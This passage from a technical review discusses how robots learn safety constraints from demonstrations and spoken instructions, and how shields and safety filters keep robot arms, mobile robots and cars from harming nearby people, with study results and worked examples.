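The quality of the boundary depends on the examples. In a simple test with a known correct boundary and 1,600 correctly labelled states, the learned function classified about 4% of unsafe states as safe. When safe examples greatly outnumbered near-dangerous ones, the boundary became too permissive. Yang and colleagues report that SECURE still performed well with up to 50% of the labels wrong. This is surprising because if a random half of the labels in a balanced dataset are wrong, the labels contain no information about which states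 are safe.

### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

In the user study, 12 people each taught a robot to serve coffee while they reached for a book and looked up pages in it. They demonstrated the task five times. The researchers then replayed the movements, paused the robot at four points, and asked participants to show safe and unsafe positions for their own arm and safe and unsafe tilts of the cup. This took less than an hour per person.

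In a second session, participants worked beside the robot and rated it. The researchers trained the policy on either the participant's own demonstrations or everyone's, and independently made the same choice for the boundary. The table gives the mean ratings for the four combinations.

| Policy learned from | Boundary learned from | Task (of 105) | Safety (of 42) | Perceived safety (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
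| Own data | Own data | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own data | Everyone's data | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's data | Own data | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's data | Everyone's data | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

The combination of a shared policy and a personal boundary scored highest on all three scales. Perhaps people agree on how to serve coffee but differ on how close the cup may come. One participant said the personal boundary matched their comfort zone exactly. With the shared boundary, one person felt the robot was aiming the cup at their face, while another found the robot needlessly cautious.

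The ratings do not show a consistent benefit from personal boundaries. When the policy came from the participant's own data, the shared boundary scored higher on every scale. Averaged over both policies, personal boundaries scored slightly lower for safety (33.4 against 34.3) and perceived safety (34.8 against 35.6). None of the differences was statistically significant. All four versions had a shield, so the study cannot show how much the shield contributed to the fairly high ratings.

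SECURE also assumes that everything in a task demonstration is safe. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), a study with eight participants, about 4% of demonstrations could have damaged the robot or the equipment. SECURE would treat the states in those demonstrations as good behaviour. SECURE also needs a model that predicts where each action leads, so Yang and colleagues describe the method's safety as empirical rather than guaranteed.

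### Learning limits without examples of danger

Later methods try to learn constraints without near-dangerous examples. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer a constraint from the higher-reward options an expert passes up. Suppose someone always steers the office delivery robot along the five-move detour, which earns 6.6, when the three-move route past the quiet room would earn 8.1. If the person is trying to maximize reward, some constraint must forbid the shorter route.

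The method uses the demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, then simulates small changes to the expert's actions. If a change would have earned more reward, the method assumes it breaks the unknown constraint and uses it as an example of what to avoid. On five simulated robot tasks, this reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with the main earlier method, which also needed data from policies that might break the constraint.

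The method assumes that the reward is known and that the demonstrator acts almost optimally. A person who takes a detour by mistake would appear to be obeying a rule. The method also treats a soft preference as a hard constraint. Someone who would accept two extra moves to avoid the door, but not four, gives the same demonstration as someone who would never pass it. To tell them apart, the robot would need to see what each does when the detour is longer.

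In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier function from watching an expert, without a record of the expert's actions or labels for safe and unsafe states. They assume that the expert's behaviour is safe and the learner's is unsafe, and train the function to tell the two apart. The method reduced collisions in simulated navigation and also worked on a real robot with obstacle layouts not seen in training. If it were applied to household preferences, however, the robot could treat habits as rules. If someone always walks to the left of a table, the robot may learn to avoid the right side, even if the person doesn't care which side it uses.

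With *AnySafe* (2025), a person gives a robot arm an image of an unwanted outcome, such as objects swept into a particular part of a table, and the robot avoids similar outcomes. The person can change the image while the robot is in use. The system requires considerable preparation, though. The researchers first recorded 1,300 runs, 1,000 of them with random actions, and used 300 labelled runs to teach the system which outcomes count as similar.

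### Telling, showing, or both

A spoken or written rule can cover many situations at once. "Never move onto carpet" applies in every kitchen, if the robot can recognise carpet. If someone taught the same rule by demonstration in one room, the robot might instead learn to avoid the corner where the carpet was. A person can also read a rule and notice that it again requires the missing tomato slice, whereas they can only check the boundary in a neural network by testing it.

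Demonstrations are better suited to distances, angles and speeds. They can also set how strongly a safety system responds. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) let a drone operator replay a flight and mark where the warning forces on the control stick should have been stronger or weaker. Learning from these marks brought the system's forces closer to what the operator wanted, reducing the mean squared error by 23.1%. In a test with a real drone, the operator asked for no warning force at one obstacle, and the system learned to give none. The learning affects only the warnings, because the operator always controls the drone directly.

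People can also combine explanations with demonstrations. In *CIVIL* (2025), people demonstrated a task while placing markers and saying what mattered. They gave about 9 demonstrations in five minutes this way, compared with about 11 otherwise, but the robot learned better, which the researchers attribute to the added context. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about before asking for a demonstration, so that the person knows what to show. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that works out which demonstrations would be most informative, so that it can learn constraints from fewer of them. Yang and colleagues had proposed similar questions about uncertain regions as a next step for SECURE.

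In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people combined typed corrections with demonstrations to teach a robot arm preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Over five rounds of correction, the system retained what it had learned, while the alternatives got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. The researchers chose the preferences in advance, so the study tested whether people could convey a preference they were given, not whether they could work out their own. The system encodes the preference in a learned reward, so the preference is not a hard constraint.

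Little is known about how well people without technical training can teach a robot their preferences at home over several visits. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a planned study of this, in which participants with no background in robotics or computer science will choose and demonstrate their own household tasks over three visits, with automated training and feedback.

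## Constraints given in ordinary language

In the study of kitchen failures, researchers turned each online worker's sentence into a shield by hand. At home or on a hospital ward, a person would want to speak to the robot while it works and have it comply at once, so software has to translate the instruction. Several systems now do this, some by putting the new rule in a removable layer on top of the robot's policy and others by changing the policy itself.

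### Rules laid over a policy

*Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays* (Brawer, Ghose and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that helps a person make breakfast. The meal is a main dish, either one of six kinds of oatmeal or cereal, and a microwaved side dish. The robot's policy gives each possible next action a probability. When the person gives a command, the software matches it to a template and produces an if-then rule in the logic programming language Prolog. This rule, called an overlay, changes the probabilities wherever its condition holds.

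Prohibitory overlays lower the probability of the actions they describe, and permissive overlays raise it. A transfer overlay moves the probability of one action to another, so a robot that used to do a job itself might instead talk the person through it.

Suppose the robot is about to add a topping, and its policy gives nuts a probability of 0.5, fruit 0.3 and chocolate 0.2. When the person says "no nuts", the program sets the probability of nuts to zero and rescales the rest, so fruit rises to 0.6 and chocolate to 0.4. If the person then asks for more chocolate and a permissive overlay doubles its weight, chocolate rises to about 0.57. When the person withdraws both rules, the robot returns to its original probabilities, because the overlays never changed the policy itself. An overlay that sets a probability to zero works like a preemptive shield, while one that only reduces it expresses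 a soft preference.

The order of the rules can matter. Suppose a robot can fetch fruit, nuts or chocolate, and someone says "no fruit" and later "fruit instead of nuts". A program that applies the rules in that order moves the probability of nuts onto fruit, so the robot may fetch fruit. In the reverse order, only chocolate remains. Either result could be right, depending on whether the person has changed their mind about fruit.

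Brawer and colleagues tested the overlays on cooking tasks in simulation and on a physical robot. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that users had to correct the robot less often. This is expected, because a rule keeps applying after a single correction would have stopped helping. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that researchers still need to study how people perceive such a system.

Other systems use a person's words to change the policy permanently. In *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), the user stops the robot and says what it should have done. A language model then replaces the faulty actions in the record with better ones, and the robot retrains on the result. This raised its success rate by 17.8% on average. But the correction is spread across a neural network's weights, so nobody can find and delete it. The system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) stores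 corrections such as "grasp the cup from the top" in a skill file and rebuilds the policy from that file, so the robot can apply what it learned by placing a cup on a table to placing a box on a shelf. Permanent changes suit advice on how to do a task much better than they suit a temporary request, such as to be quiet tonight.

### From a sentence to a forbidden region

Commands for the breakfast robot had to fit a template. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, let people phrase their instructions freely and had a language model, GPT-4o, fill in the template. Their robot drives through rooms, and people can give it new instructions at any time. They sort these instructions into three classes:

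- Spatial exclusion keeps the robot out of a place, such as a swimming pool, the space under a table, or a 0.25 m margin around a car.
- Kinematic modulation limits how fast the robot moves, either everywhere or in some places, as in "slow down on the carpet".
- Abstract intent covers vague requests such as "be extra careful near stairs", which the language model has to turn into a limit on place or speed.

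The template has five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. For "be quiet around the bed", the language model might enter "intent", "bed", 1 m, 0.3 m/s and 0.5 radians per second. These numbers are invented for illustration, but the language model has to supply some because the speaker gave none. The template has no field for noise, so it can express "quiet" only as moving slowly or keeping away, and a robot with a loud fan could comply while standing beside the bed. Feng and colleagues point out that programmers can add fields.

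Next, the robot has to find the bed. One image model accepts any word and roughly outlines the matching object. A second model draws accurate outlines but does not match them to words, so the robot keeps the ones that overlap enough with the rough outline. It uses a depth camera to convert the pixels inside them into points in space, and accumulates these points as it moves so that it still has the bed's position when the camera faces elsewhere. Finally, it projects the points onto a floor plan. This also handles "do not go under the table", because the projected tabletop covers the floor beneath it.

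A function l then measures how far the robot's state x is from breaking the instruction. Let d be the distance from the robot to the object on the floor plan, v the robot's speed and ω its turning speed. The functions for the three classes are:

Exclusion: l(x) = d

Modulation: l(x) = min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω)

Intent: l(x) = max(d, min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω))

The state is forbidden if l(x) − buffer ≤ 0. A minimum works like "and" because it is positive only if the robot is under both speed limits. A maximum works like "or", so it should be enough for the robot to be either far from the bed or slow.

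Taken literally, the formulas don't quite do this. Suppose the robot is moving at 0.1 m/s, 0.6 m from the bed. The larger term is 0.6, and subtracting the buffer of 1 leaves −0.4, so the state is forbidden. Slowing down further cannot help, because the speed term never exceeds 0.3. The formula therefore turns "be quiet around the bed" into "stay a metre away from the bed". The modulation formula contains no distance term, so "move slowly near the sofa" would slow the robot everywhere.

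Subtracting the buffer from the distance alone solves both problems:

l(x) = max(d − buffer, min(v_max − v, ω_max − ω))

The software presumably does something similar. For a robot driving straight ahead, this version gives sensible answers:

| Distance to bed | Speed | d − buffer | v_max − v | Larger of the two | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.0 | yes |
| 0.6 m | 0.5 m/s | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | no |
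| 0.6 m | 0.2 m/s | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |

When several instructions are active, a state is forbidden if it breaks any of them, so its overall margin is the smallest of the individual margins. The margin to walls and furniture is included in this minimum.

### Changing the motion as little as possible

The filter checks the robot's next command at every control step. It samples 50 sequences of commands, simulates each over a short horizon, and scores each by its smallest margin. It then samples again around the best sequence. The highest score is the largest margin the filter has found that the robot could maintain over the whole horizon.

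Feng and colleagues built two versions of the filter. The "least-restrictive" filter passes the planner's command through as long as its simulated path keeps a margin of more than 0.25, the robot's radius in metres. Otherwise it substitutes the safest command it has found. The "smooth-blending" filter scores 25 standard commands. Like the shield in SECURE, it discards any that would reduce the margin too quickly near the boundary, then executes the remaining one closest to the planner's command. It takes about 10 milliseconds per step, compared with 2 for the least-restrictive filter, but is particularly good at slowing the robot gradually.

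Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither version formally guarantees safety over time. The filter checks only a short way ahead and relies on random samples, so finding a safe path now does not ensure that it will find one at the next step. The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues compute by solving a game do guarantee safety over time, but computing them requires knowing the rule before the robot starts. Instead of a proof, Feng and colleagues argue that their robot can always stop within a few steps. Stopping satisfies "keep out" and "go slowly" if nothing else moves, as they assume, but it would not protect a robot that stops in front of an approaching trolley.

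### Did the robot obey and still arrive?

Feng and colleagues tested their system in 12 simulated environments, with five runs for each instruction, a limit of 35 seconds and noise-free sensors. They compared it with two baselines, Safe-Geom and Safe-Lang. Safe-Geom only avoids collisions and never receives the instruction. Safe-Lang, an earlier method, turns language into regions to avoid but cannot handle speed limits or buffers. They gave Safe-Lang the same filter as their own system, so any difference between the two systems comes from how they interpret the instruction and locate the objects.

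Each cell in the table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot kept to the instruction, and then the percentage in which it also reached its goal without a collision.

| Instruction | Runs | New system | Safe-Lang | Safe-Geom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not go beneath an object | 25 | 100 / 92 | 96 / 80 | 80 / 52 |
| Keep a margin | 10 | 100 / 80 | – | 0 / 0 |
| Move slowly | 30 | 93 / 90 | – | 17 / 10 |
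| Several rules at once | 15 | 93 / 73 | – | 33 / 20 |
| Vague intent | 10 | 100 / 60 | – | 0 / 0 |

When told to avoid things such as rugs or a swimming pool, the robot complied in every run, compared with 70% of runs for Safe-Lang and 25% for Safe-Geom. Safe-Lang often drew the forbidden region so large that no route remained, and it ran out of time for this reason in 45% of those runs.

Safe-Geom's scores mainly show how often a robot would break an instruction it had not been given. The comparison with Safe-Lang is more informative about the method, but it covers only 9 of the 22 instructions. The new system's most common failure was not reaching the goal. With vague instructions, it never broke the rule, but it did not reach the goal in 4 of 10 runs, twice because the forbidden region was too large and twice because the filter kept overriding the planner. It also broke the "move slowly"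 rule in 2 of 30 runs despite perfect sensors.

These results depended on the route planner as well as the filter. The planner also received the forbidden regions and looked for the shortest path around them, so the filter only had to correct the robot's movements along the way. If the planner had ignored the instruction, the robot would probably have spent much more time at the edge of the forbidden region, trying to get in.

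In the hardware test, a small wheeled robot in a cluttered office was given the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk". Safe-Geom took the shortcut under the desk. Safe-Lang marked too much of the room as forbidden and ran out of time. The new system went round the desk and reached its goal, although reflective monitors disturbed its depth camera and its position estimate drifted. The test shows that the method can work outside a simulator, but one instruction in one office is too little to estimate how often it would.

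### A filter that learns what the words forbid

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written task directly into movements. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) found in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that the simplest way to give such a robot a constraint, adding words like "avoid the wine bottle" to the task description, can have little effect on its actions. They therefore trained a separate filter that receives the constraint in words and checks the actions of a robot arm.

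The filter learns by RL, but not from a sum of rewards. Let h(s) be the margin in state s, for example the distance between the arm and the bottle minus the smallest distance allowed. The value of a state is the worst margin that will occur even if the arm does its best from then on:

V(s) = min { h(s), max V(s′) }

The maximum runs over the available actions, and s′ is the state each action leads to. Suppose the arm is moving so fast that its margins over the next few steps will be at best 20 cm, 5 cm and −2 cm. The value is then already −2 cm, although the bottle is 20 cm clear of the limit. The filter therefore has to intervene earlier, while the value is still positive.

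The camera-based version of the filter takes its input from inside π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model, which combines the images, the constraint and the arm's position into one list of numbers. "Latent" in the paper's title refers to this internal representation. Because the constraint is part of the input, the same scene can have different values for "avoid the milk box" and "avoid the wine bottle". While the robot works, the filter lets an action through if its estimated value is above a small threshold. Otherwise it samples alternatives and executes the acceptable one closest to the original.

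Tabbara and colleagues tested one filter for all the constraints in each task. The table gives percentages over 50 simulated scenes for the camera version.

| Task | Constraint kept, no filter | Constraint kept, with filter | Task done, no filter | Task done, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block, avoiding named objects | 24 | 54 | 100 | 40 |
| Wipe a surface, avoiding named objects | 16 | 28 | 62 | 6 |
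| Stack three blocks in a stated order | 0 | 80 | 0 | 52 |
| Stack four blocks in a stated order | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

For wiping, "task done" is the share of dirt removed. In the stacking tasks, the controller always reached for the nearest block, and the researchers made sure that block was the wrong one, so the controller could not succeed without the filter.

The filter increased compliance in every task, but the robot often obeyed the constraints without finishing the task. In the stacking tasks, many failures happened after the filter had guided the arm to the right block. The controller then placed the block badly, the arm hit the blocks already stacked, or the filter moved the arm out of the camera's view.

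The robot wiped only 9% of the dirt even when the filter had the exact positions of all objects, so poor vision does not explain the wiping result. A more likely cause is that the controller has no information about the constraint, so it keeps heading for the dirt on the same path and the filter keeps pushing it back. The navigation robot, by contrast, had a planner that could look for another route.

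To check that the filter follows the words rather than avoiding every object, the researchers steered the arm towards either a named or an unnamed object. In the block-moving task, the arm touched the unnamed object in 74% of runs and the named one in 26%. With objects that had not appeared in the filter's training, the figures were 60% and 52%, so the words made little difference. The filter handled new colours better. With three blocks, two of them in unfamiliar colours, the arm picked up the right ones in 82% of runs.

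The words also only select which object the margin refers to. "Do not spill anything" would need a different margin, and spilling is hard to express as a formula. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested whether vision-language models could tell from images whether the robot had disturbed an object it should avoid. The best of the eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95% of the harmless images but only 56% of the failures. Several others classified nearly every image as harmless, which is more dangerous in a safety filter than raising false alarms.

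### If the robot learned under such a filter

Both filters act on a finished controller while it runs. The navigation robot uses a conventional planner that does not learn. Tabbara and colleagues trained their filter by RL but left the task controllers unchanged. If a robot learned its task with the filter in place, the filter would push back during training. The robot could then learn that the filter blocks a path past the wine bottle, and look for another.

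However, spoken instructions come and go, which causes a problem that permanent rules do not. Suppose a delivery robot on a hospital ward can reach a desk in three steps by passing a bed, worth 8.1, or in five steps by a detour, worth 6.6. On half of its trips, a nurse has asked it to be quiet around the bed. The filter then slows the robot, so passing the bed takes nine steps and is worth 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3. If the robot's state does not include the instruction, the Q-value for passing the bed settles near the average of 8.1 and 4.3, which is 6.2. This is less than 6.6, so the robot always takes the detour, even when the bed is empty and no one has asked for quiet.

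Making the active instructions part of the state solves this. The robot then learns to pass the bed when it may drive normally and to take the detour otherwise. A Q-table grows quickly with this approach, since ten instructions that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. A neural network that receives the instruction as text, as the filter of Tabbara and colleagues does, could share experience between similar requests. It would also need training on many different instructions before anyone gave it one.

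Language can also influence learning through the reward. In the user study of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the learned reward changed after each typed correction, so the next movement participants saw reflected everything they had said so far. A robot trained this way can plan around a person's wishes without a filter to correct its actions, but those wishes are not hard constraints.

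### Misread instructions and conflicting requests

Errors can occur when the language model fills in the template or when the robot uses its cameras to find the object. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. It filled in the template correctly in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. It never acted on a wrong reading, but the test used only 12 instructions, which the researchers had chosen to suit the template.

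Asking helps only when the language model detects that something is unclear. If it interprets "stay away from the bed" as a distance of 20 cm and detects no ambiguity, the robot won't ask. The robot could instead read back every completed template: "I will stay at least 20 cm from the bed. Is that right?" This is easy because the template holds a handful of plain values that a person can check. The learned filter has no such intermediate step, so nobody can tell that it has misread a constraint until the arm moves.

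Tabbara and colleagues told the robot to grasp a cube of a certain colour when the scene contained only cylinders. In 64% of runs, the arm took the cylinders of that colour. The speaker may have wanted this, or may have been thinking of a cube that someone had since removed. The researchers note that whether the filter should refuse or accept the closest match depends on the user's intent. Accepting the closest match does little harm when the missing object is a toy, but could be dangerous when it is a medicine bottle.

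Confirming the wording of an instruction does not catch mistakes in perception. If the robot fails to detect the bed, it will drive past at full speed after correctly repeating the instruction. If it maps the bed as too large, it may stand still, and the person will not know why. Showing the forbidden region on a floor plan would reveal both errors. When the robot is stuck, the filter could also report which instruction has the smallest margin, which it already calculates. If the robot said, "I can't get past because you asked me to stay away from the chairs," the person would know which rule to relax.

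Instructions can also conflict. Feng and colleagues tell the language model to ask for clarification when this happens, which works if the conflict is clear from the wording. "Keep a metre from the bed" and "keep a metre from the wardrobe" sound compatible, but if the gap between the two is 1.5 m wide, the robot cannot pass. The language model receives no measurements of the room, so it cannot detect this conflict, which appears only when the robot reaches the gap.

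When two people want different things, asking one of them to clarify may not settle the matter. A hospital would have to decide in advance whether a visitor can cancel a nurse's request. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) describes rules that settle such questions with exceptions inside exceptions. For example, a care robot should open the curtains when asked, unless the person is undressed, but even then it should open them if the person is highly distressed. The paper translates these rules, which cover the conflicts that somebody has anticipated, into formal logic so that a program can check whether they are consistent and work out what follows from them.

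When an instruction is unclear, the robot has to ask what the person means. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether household assistants can discover people's preferences through questions, and a method for training language models to ask them. Asking about every unclear word would soon annoy people, and the robot still has to do something while it waits for an answer. With limits on distance and speed, it can enforce the stricter reading until the person replies. If "stay away from the bed" could mean half a metre or a metre and a half, it keeps a metre and a half away and asks. This does not work when a person in the bedroom has said both "bring my pills now" and "don't come into the bedroom", because the cautious choice for one request breaks the other.

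## Robots moving close to people: hard limits and how interventions feel

A robot arm that shares a workbench with someone may have to reach past their hands, and it has a fraction of a second to respond when a hand moves. A shield can guarantee that the arm never hits anyone while it is moving, but this limit does not determine how the arm behaves just before reaching it. The arm may stand still for long periods, brake with a jerk, or slow down early and let the person go first. All three satisfy the same rule, but people may experience them very differently.

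### Stopping before a hand arrives

In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a shield for a six-jointed arm that learns at a table where a person is working. The arm must stop completely before any part of the person can touch it. The shield makes a new calculation every 4 milliseconds. Solving a game in advance, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, would be impractical here because the arm and the person can be in too many positions.

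The learner works more slowly. Every 0.2 seconds, it proposes a new set of joint angles for the arm to move towards. While the arm moves, the shield repeats these steps:

1. It plans the next short piece of the movement, followed by an emergency stop along the same path.
2. It works out all the space the arm would pass through before coming to rest.
3. It works out all the space the person could reach in that time, assuming that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an international standard.
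4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm makes the next piece of the movement. If they do, it carries out the emergency stop that the shield checked in the previous round.

The shield represents limbs and robot parts as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. A check takes half a millisecond on average.

The arm starts at rest, which is safe, and in each round it makes a movement only if the shield has already checked a stop that can follow it. The safety guarantee holds as long as the sensors locate the person within a known error and the person stays below 2 m/s. A person can still bump into the arm once it has stopped, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

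The emergency stop is deliberately hard. The limit on a joint's acceleration or braking rises from 2 rad/s² in normal movement to 10 rad/s² in an emergency, and the limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, rises from 15 to 400 rad/s³. If we ignore the jerk limit, a joint turning at its top speed of 2 rad/s takes 0.2 seconds to stop in an emergency, during which a hand can travel 0.4 m. With the normal limit, the joint would need a full second, and the hand could travel 2 m. An arm that always braked gently would therefore have to start slowing down about 2 m from a person. Hard braking lets the arm work at full speed much closer to people, but makes its stops abrupt.

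Moving slowly also helps. At 0.5 rad/s, an emergency stop takes only 0.05 seconds, so the arm can keep going until a hand is about 10 cm away.

### Learning to reach round someone

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a motion-capture recording of a person walking up to the table and working with a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 cm in each direction and the starting time by up to a second. In one task, the arm had to reach a random position, which the person sometimes blocked. In the other, the person stood on the shortest path to the goal, so the arm had to go around them or wait.

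| | Random goal | Person on the shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous collisions without the shield | about 20% of episodes | almost every episode in the first half of training, about 25% in the second |
| Dangerous collisions with the shield | none | none |
| Reaching the goal without the shield | about 65% by the end | did not learn to |
| Reaching the goal with the shield | about 65% by the end | learned to go round the person |

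In the random-goal task, the shield made the arm safe but no more successful, and the unshielded arm learned slightly faster. In the other task, the shield made learning possible. A collision ended the episode, so the unshielded arm rarely got far enough to discover a way around the person. The shielded arm stopped in time and could continue. Thumm and Althoff also tried giving the unshielded arm a large penalty for collisions and letting it choose actions more often, but neither helped.

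The simulated person's movements came from a recording, so the person never reacted to the robot. In about 10% of the random-goal episodes, the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which a real person would usually avoid. Real people may also flinch, hesitate or move faster when an arm suddenly brakes beside them, and a recording cannot show these reactions.

### The freezing robot

In about another 25% of the random-goal episodes, the shielded arm ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking its way. A related difficulty is the freezing robot problem, in which a robot does nothing because every available movement looks too risky. Even if someone is clearly reaching for a tool on the left, the shield accounts for a possible sudden lunge to the right, so the arm waits.

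Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) reduce emergency stops by checking the learner's whole next action before the arm starts it (*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*). If the action could trigger a stop, the program changes it. "Proactive replacement" draws random actions until one passes the check. "Proactive projection" looks for a nearby target, usually by moving the robot in the intended direction only as far as the way is clear. The original shield stays in place in case the person does something that makes the new action unsafe too. Thumm and colleagues report no safety violations, few emergency stops and good task performance in a standard set of simulated tasks and a task with a robot arm and a person.

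They also show why simply penalizing emergency stops is unreliable. In one simulated task, a penalty of 0.01 per stop made no difference, but with a penalty of 0.1 the robot learned to avoid stops above all else, and its performance collapsed.

Another approach, in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), relaxes the rule by letting a moving arm touch a person if the contact is too weak to injure them. The shield checks whether the arm could trap part of the body, such as a hand against the table, or would only push it aside. In experiments the paper cites, people could safely withstand forces up to 20 times higher when they were free to move away. The shield then slows the arm until its kinetic energy is below the limit for that body part and type of contact. Halving the arm's speed cuts its kinetic energy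 to a quarter, so it can often slow down where it would otherwise have stopped.

Thumm and colleagues report that the arm worked significantly better than with earlier methods and stayed below the injury thresholds. But this shield allows contact below those thresholds, so a person who does not want a robot to touch them at all would need the older rule, even though a light touch would do no harm.

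*X-Safe* (2026) protects robot arms by ruling out unsafe actions before the controller chooses one. Its guarantees hold even when someone deliberately tries to steer the arm into an obstacle, but they are probabilistic and apply only to surroundings that hardly move, so they would not cover someone reaching across the table.

### A jigsaw puzzle beside a moving arm

A safety guarantee does not ensure that people feel safe. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues tested this with 28 people who had little or no experience of robots. Each person assembled a children's jigsaw puzzle 12 times over three separate days, fetching the pieces one at a time from the base of a working robot arm. The arm repeated simple planned movements and did not learn, but the check on its movements was an earlier version of the one Thumm and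 Althoff use.

For 13 participants, the arm stopped whenever they entered a fixed zone around its workspace. Pereira and colleagues calculated the zone's margin from the longest time the arm might need to stop, 0.174 seconds, and a delay of 0.012 seconds in the sensors and software. At 2 m/s, a person covers 0.37 m in the combined time. For the other 15, instead of using a fixed zone, the software kept calculating where the person could reach and slowed the arm only when it might otherwise be unable to stop in time.

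| | No fixed zone | Fixed zone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's idle time per puzzle (median) | 36 s | 57 s |
| Person's time per puzzle (median) | 137 s | 129 s |
| Needed more time to adapt to the robot | 6 of 15 | 1 of 13 |

Without the fixed zone, the robot lost 36% less time, and the advantage lasted until the final day. People's finishing times did not differ significantly between the groups. One participant in the group without a zone described taking pieces from one side while the arm was working on the other. This would have been pointless with the fixed zone, because the arm stopped whenever the person was anywhere in the workspace.

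After one puzzle, the two groups felt about equally safe. After 12, both felt safer than at the start, but those with the fixed zone felt safer than those without it (p = .010). The researchers suggest that this was because the arm stopped earlier and further away. An experiment that ended after the first puzzle would not have shown this difference. The result needs repeating, because the groups were small and this was one of nine such comparisons of questionnaire answers.

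Only one person in each group found it annoying when the robot arm waited for them, and only three of the 28 disagreed that they felt safer when it did. But in the corridor study by Zhou and colleagues, people complained most about a robot that blocked their way. The arm paused beside its own workbench, where it probably wasn't in anyone's way, so whether people mind a robot freezing may depend largely on where it stops.

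Even after many encounters, some people misunderstood the arm. One thought it hurried after a pause to make up for lost time, and another thought it was gradually adapting to them. Pereira and colleagues suggest adding lights or a display to show when the arm is slowing down for someone, and braking more gently so that the arm starts slowing earlier and moves more smoothly. Gentler braking would lose some of the time they had saved, as the braking calculation above shows.

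### Planning around one's own shield

Emergency stops often happen because the robot's plan doesn't account for the shield. A planner may send a robot through a narrow gap because that is the fastest route, although the shield will probably stop it there. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) includes the shield in the plan. When its planner considers an action, it calculates what the robot would do after any override by the shield, and counts the override against that action.

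For example, suppose the office delivery robot gets a penalty of 4 for passing a person and 6 for waiting until they go by. If it passes and the person steps into its path, the shield makes it brake hard, which adds a penalty of 10 for lost time and discomfort. A planner that ignores the shield compares 4 with 6 and always passes. If there is a 30% chance that the person steps out, a planner that includes the shield calculates an expected penalty of 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 7 for passing, so it waits. If the chance is 10%, the expected penalty is only 5, so it passes. The shield protects the person in every case, but a robot that plans for it brakes hard less often.

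These numbers could also reflect a person's preferences. For someone who hates sudden stops, a programmer could raise the penalty for an override from 10 to 30. The penalty for passing would then be 7 even at a 10% chance, and the robot would give way early without any change to the shield.

Hu and colleagues calculate these chances from a model that assumes people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goals. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where β measures how strongly the person favors lower-cost actions. If two actions have costs of 1 and 2, the person picks the lower-cost one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. As the robot watches, it updates its estimates of β and of the person's goal, such as which lane a driver wants to be in.

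Considering every possible future would take far too long, so the main version of the planner follows a few representative ones. It chooses futures that differ, especially in when the shield would intervene, and takes about 60 milliseconds to find a plan.

Hu and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated self-driving car in 50 trials of overtaking on a highway and 50 at an intersection. The other driver's movements came from recordings of real traffic. They compared it with a planner that used the same shield, predicted the other driver in the same way and received a penalty for coming too close, but did not take the shield into account when planning. The new planner's total cost over the drive was at least 16% lower on average, and it triggered the shield less often when overtaking. In one trial, it predicted that the other car would move to the right, stayed behind it in the left lane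 until there was room, and passed without triggering the shield.

The recorded drivers could not react to the robot's car. In 50 further overtaking trials with a simulated driver who did react, the new planner still did better, although it assumes that other drivers do not react.

This arrangement uses predictions only where mistakes are tolerable. If the robot wrongly predicts that a person will stand still, the shield still prevents a collision because it allows for the worst case, and the only result is a sudden stop. The study included no survey of passengers or other drivers about how the cars' behaviour felt, so it shows that overrides became rarer but not that people noticed or cared.

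### The same limit, enforced late or early

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest comparison of two ways to enforce the same limit, and it includes people's reports of how the interventions felt. In the study, 83 people drove in a realistic racing simulator, some with a safety filter that intervened at the last moment, some with one that intervened earlier and more gently, and some with no filter. Both filters corrected the actions of human drivers, not those of a learning robot.

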